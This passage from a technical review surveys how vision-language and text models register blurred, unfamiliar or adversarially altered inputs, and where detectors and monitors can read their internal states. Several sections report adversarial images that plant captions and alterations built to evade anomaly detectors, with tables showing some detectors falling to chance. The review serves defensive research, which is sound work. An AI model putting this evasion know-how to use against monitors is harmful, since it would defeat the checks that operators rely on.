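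On RePOPE, a model may often keep the same answer even when it is reacting to the blur. A model that answers "no" whenever it cannot see the object would change its "yes" answers to "no" as the blur increases. It would keep its original "no" answers, which are about half of the total and nearly all correct, so its accuracy would fall to around 50%. That is close to what Zhou and colleagues measured, yet this model would be reacting to the blur in every picture. Tracking "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this happened.

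### The same photographs, asked two ways

The form of the question can also affect whether a model uses visual evidence. In a small experiment described on an online forum in 2026, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to "Is there a lamp in this image?" for all 39 photographs without a lamp, as it did for photographs with one. But when the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog", it picked the object in the picture in 77 of 78 trials, counting the answer "Dalmatian" as "dog".

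The experimenter also converted the decoder's states at the image positions into a ranking of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The absent lamp ranked 111th when the question mentioned it, and absent objects that the question did not mention ranked 430th. The difference between present and absent objects was therefore readable from these states, even though the model answered "yes" for both.

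The two questions need slightly different evidence, though. To choose between a lamp and a dog, the model only has to find the dog; it needs no evidence that the lamp is missing. The constant "yes" also seems to depend on the set-up, in which the question came before the image. In Zhang's tests the same model answered 83% of POPE questions correctly, which it could not have done by always saying "yes". In a monitor based only on yes-or-no answers, a tendency to agree could still look like a failure to register the image.

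### Output confidence on damaged images

If damage rarely changes the answer, it might at least lower the model's confidence. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions. They applied 19 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and simulated weather, at five strengths, and compared 13 models' probabilities for the K answer options before and after. They measured uncertainty as

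S(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

| Answer before and after damage | Share of cases | Average change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right, still right | 39.9% | +0.029 |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8% | +0.012 |
| Wrong, still wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 |

Weighted by these shares, damage raised uncertainty by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models became less certain after the damage in 52% of more than a million comparisons, and more certain in 36%. Someone who compared the answers for both versions of a picture and guessed that the less certain one came from the damaged version would be right only about 58% of the time, counting the remaining cases as ties, and a real monitor couldn't make this comparison because it doesn't have the clean version.

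The models also stayed confident when damage led them to a wrong answer. Sui and colleagues score each answer by how far the top option's probability is from 1 if the answer is right, or from 0 if it is wrong. When a right answer with probability p₁ becomes a wrong one with probability p₂, the score changes by p₂ − (1 − p₁), or p₁ + p₂ − 1. The average change was 0.679, so the top option's probability averaged 0.84 across the two versions of the picture.

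BENCH-C overstates how often damage changes answers because it includes only questions on which three small models had wavered under damage. That selection should make the effect of damage on confidence easier to see, but the effect is still small. However, the probabilities cover only the listed options, so they don't show whether damage makes a model more likely to write that it can't read the picture.

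### When the decoder makes up for a weak encoder

Other evidence suggests that decoders do more with poor visual input than these failures imply. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether LLaVA-type models could identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, from the image patches that show them. At each decoder layer, they converted a patch's state into a ranking of the vocabulary and scored the correct word by

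r = 1 − log(rank) / log|V|,

where |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary. A word in first place scores 1, and one in 16th place out of 32,000 scores 0.73. The test covered 2,840 parts in 567 images.

The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the decoder barely lowered the scores, so the encoder normally supplies most of what the decoder needs to name the part. Blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder lowered the scores sharply. But when they blocked it only in the encoder, the decoder recovered much of the loss, and in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA the scores came close to normal.

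Recovery depended on which encoder layers had their attention blocked. When the last six of CLIP's 24 layers were blocked, the larger LLaVA did almost as well as normal, though it took a few more decoder layers to reach its usual scores. Blocking the last 18 hurt it about as much as blocking all 24, so the decoder could not replace some of the encoder's early processing. Smaller models recovered less.

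The decoder can repair some weaknesses in what the encoder passes on, as cross-attention did in translation. This makes it less plausible that the path from the encoder to the output is permanently blocked.

Blocked attention and blur do different kinds of damage, however. In Takishita and colleagues' experiment, every patch still showed its part of the picture clearly, and the decoder only had to relate the patches to each other. Blur removes detail before the image reaches the encoder, so the decoder can only infer that detail from the surroundings, much as Zhou and colleagues' model gave an ostrich the usual two legs.

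## Deliberately altered images

Researchers call a deliberately altered picture an adversarial image. Unlike a blurred picture, it keeps its detail. The alteration may be meant to cause any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a caption naming an object the photograph doesn't show. Such alterations can change an encoder's vectors greatly, as with the X-ray altered to match a photograph of Santa Claus, but they don't always change the model's answer.

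*Corrupted but Correct* studies how Qwen2.5-VL-7B responds to 200 COCO photographs that were altered to make it write "A coconut.", a caption far from any of COCO's object categories. The model often described the real contents of the photographs anyway, and the paper examines which part of the model prevented the planted caption.

They sorted the photographs by a loss at the encoder stage, which is low if the alteration has pulled the encoder's output close to the planted caption, and by whether "coconut" appeared in the model's own description. The loss was low for 47 photographs. The word appeared in the descriptions of 38 of these, the susceptible group, but not in those of the other nine. The remaining 153 photographs had a high loss, and the researchers call them resistant.

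### The logit lens

To follow the coconut from layer to layer, the researchers used the logit lens. Several experiments described earlier, which turned decoder states into ranked lists of words, relied on the same technique. A decoder's final step multiplies its last state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score. The logit lens applies that step early, to the state hₗ after layer l:

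sₗ = W hₗ,  rank(v) = 1 + (number of tokens that score higher than v).

Suppose a layer's state gives "dog" a score of 5.1, "grass" 3.0, "coconut" 2.2 and "train" 0.4. If altering the image raises the score for "coconut" to 3.5, the word moves from third to second. Qwen2.5-VL's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, so a word can rise thousands of places and still rank far too low to be output.

The matrix W suits the last layer, and earlier states may hold the same information in a form that W cannot convert into relevant words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the top-ranked words from early layers are hard to trust. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the states for a plate in a photograph gave no relevant words until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" appeared, but the words for a hat and a bowl were already top-ranked in the earliest layers. *LatentLens* (2026)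 reports that earlier lens methods underestimate how much of an image's representation corresponds to readable words. In models built on Qwen2, the predecessor of the language model used here, those methods produced such words for fewer than 20% of the image tokens.

### Whether the decoder decides

The table shows the rank of "coconut" at the connector's output and at the decoder's last layer. The ranks for clean images are calculated from the ranks for altered images and the published changes. The researchers measured a random 50 of the 153 photographs in the resistant group.

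| Group | Connector, clean | Connector, altered | Change | Last layer, clean | Last layer, altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38) | 14,438 | 8,714 | 5,724 better | 18,978 | 15,224 | 3,754 better |
| Low loss, no "coconut" (9) | 12,532 | 10,258 | 2,274 better | 20,404 | 17,172 | 3,232 better |
| Resistant (50) | 12,190 | 8,571 | 3,619 better | 18,207 | 19,787 | 1,580 worse |

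The coconut's rank rose at the connector in every group. In the resistant group it then fell, and somewhere around layers 15 to 18 of the decoder's 28 it dropped below its level for the clean photographs. The researchers conclude that the encoder corrupts all images by a similar amount and that the decoder determines the outcome. They suggest that the decoder's middle layers add what the language model has learned to predict in a caption, which lowers the coconut's rank.

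The best evidence for this is that the ranks for the altered images at the connector were almost the same in the susceptible and resistant groups (8,714 and 8,571). But the researchers base their argument on the changes in rank, and the improvement was 58% larger in the susceptible group than in the resistant one.

The nine photographs in the middle row fit the conclusion poorly. Their improvement at the last layer was close to the susceptible group's, yet the model never wrote "coconut" for them. Like the susceptible group, they had a low loss at the encoder stage, so the last-layer change seems to follow that loss more closely than it follows the outcome, although nine photographs are very few. The paper also says that the decoder amplifies the planted signal in susceptible images, but the improvement in those images shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754, and it grew only in the group where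 the word never appeared.

A deeper problem is that the groups are defined by encoder-stage loss. A photograph counts as resistant if this loss stayed high, meaning that, by this measure, the alteration affected the encoder less. It is therefore hard to use the same groups to show that the encoder treats all photographs alike. Of the 47 photographs with a low loss, 38 (81%) ended up with "coconut" in the description, so the encoder-stage loss looks informative about the outcome.

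A linear probe on the connector's averaged output also separated susceptible from resistant photographs, with an AUROC of 0.858. The researchers report an effect size equivalent to an AUROC of 0.79 for the last-layer rank change, so the groups were at least as easy to tell apart before the decoder as after it. They acknowledge that the probe's result is partly circular, because the loss that defines the groups comes from features of the same representation that the probe reads. The probe still reached 0.630 on the unaltered photographs, so a little of the difference existed before alteration. That earlier difference may reflect subject matter, since 50% to 67% of the trucks and trains were susceptible but none of the birds or beds were.

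All this evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one planted caption. The researchers had planned to swap states between runs to test whether layers 15 to 18 suppress the coconut, but their software couldn't do it.

### A rank that never changes

Another result in the paper looks like an error. When the researchers started the model's caption with "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th as the next token for all 200 photographs, both clean and altered. They call this an "architectural constant" and treat it as the exact step at which the alteration fails.

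A decoder that uses the image should score "coconut" differently for a fruit bowl and a train, and even a tiny difference in score would move a word a few places among 152,064. The rank would be identical if the image had not entered the calculation at that step, perhaps because of an error in the code. The paper doesn't report checking for this. The image did affect the previous step, where the alteration lowered the probability of "A" by an average of 0.25 to 0.33.

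The constant rank also conflicts with the puzzle that motivated the study. The researchers say the average loss over the planted caption's three tokens fell to near zero when they supplied the preceding words. But a token ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, because every token above it is at least as probable. Its loss is therefore at least log 3,488, or about 8.2, and the average over three tokens is at least 2.7 even if the model is certain of the other two. The two results can't both come from the same calculation. The layer-by-layer ranks vary with the image, so this fault would not explain them, but the token-level result adds no support to the claim about the decoder.

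### Replacing the encoder

Replacing only the encoder gives stronger evidence about its role. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder to produce similar vectors for clean and altered pictures, and to keep altered pictures close to their correct captions. They then replaced LLaVA-1.5's original encoder with this one and left the rest of the model unchanged.

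With the new encoder, the average CIDEr score for captions of altered images rose from 5.9 to 41.5, and accuracy on questions about them rose from 2.5% to 30.1%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 102.4 to 80.8 and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 47.5%. These alterations were designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a chosen caption, and LLaVA is older than Qwen2.5-VL. Even so, a large gain from changing only the encoder is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Corrupted but Correct* that robustness is "substantially a property of the language decoder's prior, not the visual encoder".

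The size of the gain depends on how the researchers made the test images. In their printed examples, they altered pictures to mislead the original LLaVA and then swapped the encoder. Such alterations are easier for the new encoder to withstand than ones aimed at it. If they did the same in the main tests, the 30.1% is too favourable. The decoder evidently matters too, since it writes the answers, and most answers about altered images were still wrong.

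### Altered, or successfully altered

*Corrupted but Correct* conflates detecting that somebody has altered an image with detecting that the alteration will change the answer, though a monitor might have to do either. All 200 photographs in the study were altered, so a detector that flagged every one would find all the alterations but could not predict which ones would change the answer.

The researchers argue that defences at the encoder "cannot see the signal" that determines the model's behaviour. If they are right, an encoder monitor would be poor at predicting which alterations succeed, but it could still be good at finding altered images. The improved rank at the connector in all three groups is a reason to expect this. The study did not test it, because its probe compared altered photographs only with each other. The researchers recommend placing an anomaly detector between the connector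 and the decoder.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, built a detector that bears on both matters. It makes K = 10 slightly changed copies T₁(x) … T_K(x) of an image x, by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking pixels, and compares their encoder vectors with the original's:

c(x) = (1/K) Σ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))).

Such changes barely move the vectors of a clean image but tend to move those of an altered image further, because the alteration depends on exact pixel values. This first check needs only the encoder. If c(x) is too low, the vision-language model describes the image and all ten copies, and a second check compares the meanings of the finished descriptions.

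In tests on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL, the detector caught 91% to 99.9% of altered images, depending on the model and the type of alteration, and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. The encoder check passed nearly all of the clean images that got through. Comparing the descriptions cleared only another 0.5% to 1% of clean images, although writing the descriptions took about ten times as long as writing a single caption.

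Kadvil and colleagues say that the altered images their detector missed were mostly ones whose alteration had failed to mislead the model. Their figures for Qwen3-VL support this. The detector missed 8.8% of images with the type of alteration it caught least often. For that type, captions scored 0.565 for similarity to human ones without any repair, 0.704 when the system repaired only flagged images, and 0.705 when it repaired every image. If the missed images had been misdescribed as badly as the average altered image, repairing only flagged images would have lowered the score by about 0.012 instead of 0.001. For alterations that work by moving the encoder's vectors, a larger movement seems to make an image both easier to detect and more likely to mislead the model.

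Kadvil and colleagues set the detector's threshold on COCO, and it did not transfer well to Flickr8k. The detector still caught nearly all altered images from Flickr8k but flagged more of the clean ones than it did on COCO. Even on COCO, when 5% of images were altered, only about 57% of the images it flagged were altered ones.

### Distances in the encoder's space

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, look for altered images by their position among clean ones. Two of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the nearest neighbours, are close relatives of the scores used for unfamiliar images. A third, local intrinsic dimensionality, compares the distances r₁ … r_k to the k nearest clean images with the largest of them:

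LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(rⱼ / r_max)]⁻¹.

An image with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a score of 1.4, while one with neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has a score of 19. A high score means all the neighbours are about equally far away, as happens when an image sits apart from the clean ones.

The researchers also prove that altered images lie further from random clean images, but only by assuming that alteration pushes vectors well outside the region that clean vectors occupy. The experiments are more persuasive. Each altered image had a clean original from the same collection, so the detectors could not succeed by recognising the collection. With a CLIP model, every score reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on five collections.

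The results were much worse when the alteration targeted a later part of the model. ALBEF and TCL, two older models, have another encoder that combines image and text. When the alteration targeted this combined representation, nearest-neighbour distance in the image encoder scored 0.55 and 0.57 on two collections with ALBEF, and 0.33 and 0.34 with TCL. The LID detector, which also uses the combined layers, scored between 0.74 and 0.85. An alteration can therefore disrupt a later stage while leaving little trace in the image encoder's final vector, at least as measured by a simple distance score.

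### Responses to words and questions

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with 70 general phrases in seven subject groups, such as animals, vehicles and food. They condense the similarities into 43 numbers, which include how evenly the image matches the groups and whether related phrases get similar scores. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image. The "responses" are similarities between CLIP's image and text vectors, so the method uses no decoder and is another way to read the encoder.

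The network scored between 0.91 and 1.00 when trained and tested on the same type of alteration, and between 0.90 and 1.00 when trained on one type and tested on four others. Using only CLIP's confidence in its best category was less dependable, with scores from 0.58 to 1.00. As in *VALD*, comparing the image with slightly changed copies was especially useful. In one test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, adding that comparison to the statistics on subject groups raised the share of altered images caught from 74% to 88%, and the full set of features caught 93%.

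*PIP* (2024) asks a large vision-language model an irrelevant yes-or-no question about the image, ignores the answer, and gives the model's attention pattern to a linear classifier. Clean and altered images produced clearly different patterns, so the alteration can be detected while the model processes a question unrelated to it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report better results for their encoder distances than for *PIP* on the same task.

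### Alterations made with the detector in mind

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested their scores against an attacker who knows about the scores. They used different clean reference images to make the alterations than to detect them. The table lists AUROCs for alterations to the image alone, first for ordinary alterations and then for ones made to evade the detector. The two CLIP models have different types of image encoder.

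| Model | Collection | Nearest neighbours, ordinary | Nearest neighbours, evasive | LID, ordinary | LID, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, convolutional | COCO | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CLIP, transformer | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| CLIP, transformer | COCO | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ALBEF | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
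| ALBEF | COCO | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TCL | Flickr30k | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| TCL | COCO | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The researchers conclude that their method "continues to reliably distinguish" altered from clean images. That overstates the performance of the nearest-neighbour score, which fell to chance for two models on Flickr30k. LID did better in most cases, but with one CLIP model it fell to 0.32, meaning altered images usually scored as more normal than clean ones.

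Even these figures may overstate LID's performance. Across all the types of alteration tested, it detected the evasive version better than the ordinary one in 5 of 20 comparisons. An attacker would not choose an evasive alteration that is easier to detect, so a determined attacker could probably find alterations that are harder to detect than those tested. Some of the difference may also come from the number of reference images, which changed between the two tests for ALBEF and TCL.

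Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with four distance-based ones, making evasive alterations separately for each. These are the average AUROCs over three types of alteration:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Density estimate | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |

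The response profile did best, but it had scored at least 0.98 on ordinary alterations of the same three types with the same kind of encoder. It may have led because it combines many measurements, some from changed copies of the image, and an attacker needs a longer search to satisfy them all, rather than because its signal is more robust.

One type of alteration that Kadvil and colleagues tested was built to survive cropping. When their repair method used only cropped copies, captions for these images scored 0.359, almost the same as with no defence (0.360). With the full mixture of crops, blur, compression and masking, the score rose to 0.673. They did not report any alterations made to evade their detector.

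## Models without a separate encoder

Most of the detectors of altered images read the output of an image encoder, which some newer models don't have. Text models such as GPT have never had a separate encoder. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls them decoder-only because a single network processes the prompt and writes the answer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that extends this design to pictures and sound. The larger Gemma 4 models have a 550-million-parameter vision encoder. The 12B model instead cuts a picture into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies each tile's 6,912 colour values by one matrix to produce a vector of the width the language model requires. It does the same with every 40 milliseconds of sound, represented as 640 numbers.

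Asking whether a signal of abnormal input appears in the encoder or the decoder makes little sense for a model without a separate encoder. Researchers can still ask at which layer and input position the signal appears, and whether it appears during prefill or only once the model starts generating.

### Prefill in place of encoding

These models encode the input during prefill, when they turn the whole prompt into vectors before producing any output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reads 29 of these vectors at the last position of the prompt, one before the first layer and one after each of the model's 28 layers. As in vision-language models, a probe on the vector after the final layer may detect the coming answer instead of a property of the input.

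Gemma 4 12B expects text first, then images, then sound, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The states at the image positions can therefore depend on the question, so a mismatch between the question and the image could in principle show there. This is not possible in the more common layout, where the image comes first.

The text has little effect on the image states in the early layers. Harwath and colleagues gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, a matching caption or captions from other photographs, and compared the image states. These stayed almost identical up to about layer 12 of 48 and then diverged quickly. The researchers also tested the model on 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when the text, picture and sound were processed separately up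 to layer 12 and then combined. It fell to the chance level of 25% when they were combined in later layers.

Some researchers call the early decoder layers of models without a separate encoder "implicit encoders". Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, using models they trained themselves. Image states changed much more in the first decoder layers of models without an encoder than in those of models with one, while text states changed about equally in both.

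A mismatch signal at the image positions would therefore probably be weak before layer 12 in Gemma 4 12B. It could still be present, because the researchers measured only overall similarity, which can hide small differences.

For speech, the model's states were most similar to a spectrogram at layer 3, to speech sounds at layer 8 and to words at layer 9. If damage is easiest to detect in the layers that keep the most acoustic detail, a probe for static or clipping should work best in the first few layers, as it did in the Conformer speech recognisers. Harwath and colleagues did not test damaged recordings.

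Some information about a picture is lost before the first layer. Each tile has 6,912 values, but its vector has only 3,840, so some changes to a tile cancel out in the multiplication and no later layer can register them. Random noise changes a tile in all directions, so much of the noise should survive. The sound projection goes from 640 numbers to 3,840, so it doesn't have to lose any information.

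### What a visual encoder adds

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how much a picture helps a model predict the text that goes with it. Their starting point is the loss L, the average negative log-probability of each correct token, in units called nats. They computed it for the same text with the real picture, with a picture whose 32-by-32-pixel patches they had shuffled, and with a plain grey one. The visual information gain is the difference between grey and real, and it splits into two parts:

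global = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

layout = L(shuffled) − L(real).

Shuffling the patches keeps the colours, textures and shapes within each one, so the global part of the gain measures what the model gets from those. The layout part measures what it gets from the arrangement of the patches. This includes reading, since letters only make words in the right order. In one model, the loss on text about scanned documents was 1.75 with a grey picture, 1.62 with a shuffled one and 0.92 with the real one. The real picture therefore lowers the loss by 0.83 nats, of which 0.13 is global and 0.70 is layout. The 0.70 nats mean that putting the patches in the right order doubles the typical probability of the correct token.

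That model combined a small decoder with a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. The researchers trained the same decoder without the encoder, feeding pixel patches to the decoder through a single linear layer. The table compares the two models, in nats, after 40 billion training tokens.

| Type of image | Global, no encoder | Global, frozen encoder | Layout, no encoder | Layout, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
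| Captioned pictures | 0.453 | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.733 |
| Charts | 0.218 | 0.443 | 0.475 | 0.828 |
| General questions | 0.216 | 0.445 | 0.069 | 0.162 |
| Documents | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.698 |
| Science figures | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.176 |
| Screenshots | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.702 |

The encoder's lead in global information is misleading because a decoder trained with the encoder comes to depend on the picture and predicts worse when it is grey, which inflates the difference. With shuffled pictures, the two models had nearly the same loss on every type of image except charts, where the model with the encoder did worse. Ge and colleagues conclude that the encoder's net advantage is layout information, above all the ability to read. When an answer contained digits from a document, seeing the picture raised accuracy on those digits from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by only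 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points without the encoder.

Shuffling may overstate how much of the advantage comes from layout. The researchers shuffled the pixels before passing them to SigLIP 2, which processes each patch together with its neighbours. Shuffling may therefore also degrade the information the encoder passes on about single patches, and the formula counts that loss as part of the layout effect.

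Decoders without a separate encoder acquired global information faster than layout information. After one billion training tokens, they had 0.30 to 0.50 nats of global information on captioned pictures, but at most 0.03 nats of layout information. On documents, they had less than 0.005 nats of layout information. Layout information then grew slowly, and larger decoders did not acquire more of it on five of the six image types. Showing the documents twice as often did not improve reading, and neither did using smaller patches. An encoder with SigLIP 2's design but random starting weights did not improve reading either, at least over the 8 billion tokens of that run, which suggests that the benefit of SigLIP 2 comes from its earlier training and not from its structure.

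Ge and colleagues name Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL as encoder-free production models or families. Their finished versions have largely caught up with recent models that have an encoder, with 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information on documents compared with 0.65 to 0.82. The smaller Mono-InternVL rose from 0.27 after its first stage of training to 0.72 in the final release. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) shows a similar pattern in benchmark scores. With ten times the training compute, an encoder-free model's score on document questions rose from 16.8% to 40.9%, while its score on general photograph questions rose only from 48.6% to 54.6%.

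### Which damage might show first

Visual information gain measures the picture's effect on the model's predictions, not on its internal states, and computing it requires the correct text and the undamaged picture. It is therefore not an anomaly signal, even though grey and shuffled pictures are abnormal input.

A model without an encoder might register blur and noise at a stage of training when it barely registers a scrambled page. The small decoders used the colours and textures within patches almost from the start of training, and darkening, blur and noise change these. Swapping tiles or reordering the lines of a page leaves most patches intact. The hypothesis is an inference from Ge and colleagues' losses. No published study appears to have tested it, or any other anomaly signal in an encoder-free multimodal model.

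The hypothesis concerns early training, not early layers, and would matter less for a finished model like Gemma 4 12B. It could also fail for small decoders, because the input vectors include each patch's position, and a probe might detect that a page is scrambled even if the scrambling doesn't affect the predicted text. NEO and Mono-InternVL have public versions from several stages of training, so researchers could give each version clean, blurred and scrambled copies of the same pictures and train probes at every layer.

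### Unfamiliar text in decoder-only models

For text, there is direct evidence that states from a single pass over the input can separate familiar from unfamiliar material. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) wanted to detect requests outside the subject a system is meant to handle. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a text model from Google.

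At each layer, they converted the states into sparse-autoencoder features, averaged these over the text, dropped features that are common in all kinds of writing, and kept the ten strongest. They then counted, in normal texts only, how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next. With C(i, j) for that count, N(i) for the sum of the counts for i, D for the number of features and α for a small constant that keeps unseen pairs above zero, the estimated probability of a transition is

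p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD).

The anomaly score of a new text is the average of −log p over all its pairs and layers. For example, if there are four features, α is 1, and 15 of the 16 recorded transitions from feature i go to feature j, the transition to j has a probability of 16/20 and a −log p of 0.22. A transition from i that never occurred has a probability of 1/20 and a −log p of 3.0.

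The baseline was a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on normal texts. In the table's first row, the normal texts were posts from online newsgroups and the unfamiliar ones came from four other collections. In the other rows, both came from the same collection but differed in subject or purpose. The figures are AUROCs.

| Test | 2B, transitions | 2B, likelihood ratio | 9B, transitions | 9B, likelihood ratio |
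|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other collections (average of 4) | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| AG News, one subject against the rest (average of 4) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD, requests to an assistant | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The transition method beat the baseline only on AG News, and elsewhere it could do much worse. To catch 95% of film reviews from one collection, the 2B version would also have to flag 62% of the normal newsgroup posts, compared with less than 1% for the likelihood ratio. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on CLINC150 to features too coarse to tell 150 purposes apart, and suggest that the larger model's extra capacity helps. But the larger model did worse than the smaller one in the other three tests within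 a single collection.

Transitions seem to add information beyond the features themselves. A simpler score based only on which features occurred at each layer averaged an AUROC of 0.845, and one based on pairs from neighbouring layers averaged 0.916. The researchers did not compare their method with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on the same states, so it is unclear whether a simpler score would do as well. AUROC fell to 0.753 when they replaced the features with the 32 strongest raw activations, but using only those activations discards most of the state.

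"Unfamiliar" here means outside the chosen subject, since Gemma 2's training data surely included technology news. When business news was the normal material, the technology articles that scored as most normal tended to be about money, such as one on a computer maker's quarterly loss. These articles are misses according to the dataset's labels, although an operator might not consider them errors.

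### Forecasts from the last prompt position

A question can also be abnormal because the model doesn't know the answer. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small text model, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined to answer 147. A probe on its state at the last prompt position distinguished the questions it would decline from those it would answer incorrectly, with an AUROC of 0.944.

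Kazei also trained classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these at predicting whether Qwen3 would decline to answer, and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. Its lead of 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise. The probe led by only 2.4 points, also within the noise, at predicting whether Qwen3's answer would be correct, so Qwen3's state revealed much more about whether it would decline than about whether it would be right. Llama's states did predict correctness on two other collections of trivia questions, where the probe led by 21 to 25 points.

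Steering Qwen3 along the refusal direction made every answer open with the usual words of a refusal, but only about a third of these openings became real refusals. Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening words without changing the model's internal state. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. This direction controls how the model begins its answer, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it stores the model's knowledge.

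In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train similar probes on larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer other sets of factual questions correctly. A probe's score was strongly related to whether the model answered "I don't know".

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. Prompt length is a weak baseline, however. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that a classifier using only the words of the task scored 0.83 to 0.86 for three models, while probes on the models' states scored 0.81 to 0.91. Much of the probes' success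 may come from recognising hard tasks, as it may from recognising kinds of question in the vision-language tests.

The forecast also gets weaker when much of the computation happens after prefill. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, on mathematics. From low to high effort, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form the linear probe could not use.

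A probe can also predict errors while the model is still reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens, on 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer. Only 45 of these responses were eventually wrong, so the figure is imprecise. A language model fine-tuned for the task predicted errors better.

Once an answer is finished, internal states may add little to the information in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output information into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. That detector would have no finished answer to use before the model generates its first word, so the comparison does not show how useful a probe at the end of prefill is.

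## Where to place a monitor

A monitor is a detector that runs beside a deployed model and flags, blocks or reroutes cases. It can read the model's states at several points between the input and the finished answer. Reading later gives it more evidence but less time to act. The table assumes that the image or recording comes before the question, as is usual.

| Position | What a monitor can register | Earliest action | Cost | What it misses |
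|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Damage, missing content, unfamiliar material, many deliberate alterations | Before the decoder starts | A small classifier on states that already exist | Mismatches with the question, decoder mistakes on good input |
| After the connector | The same, minus anything the connector loses | Before prefill | About the same, with refitting whenever the connector changes | The same |
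| End of prefill | Also mismatches and signs of a coming error | Before the first word | The classifier, plus a wasted prefill for each rejected input | Errors that depend on later words or on chance in choosing them |
| During generation | Also loops, shifts of attention and falling confidence | Partway through the answer | A check at every token, and sometimes text to retract | Fluent, confident errors |
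| After the output | Also every claim in the answer | Before delivery, if the system holds the answer back | A full answer, sometimes a second model | Harm from text or movements already released |

A monitor at the encoder saves the most computation, because rejecting an input there avoids both the prefill and the answer. It suits questions about the input alone, such as whether a recording contains speech. *Corrupted but Correct* proposes a detector after the connector. The connector can't add information about the image, so the best possible monitor there is no better than the best possible one at the encoder.

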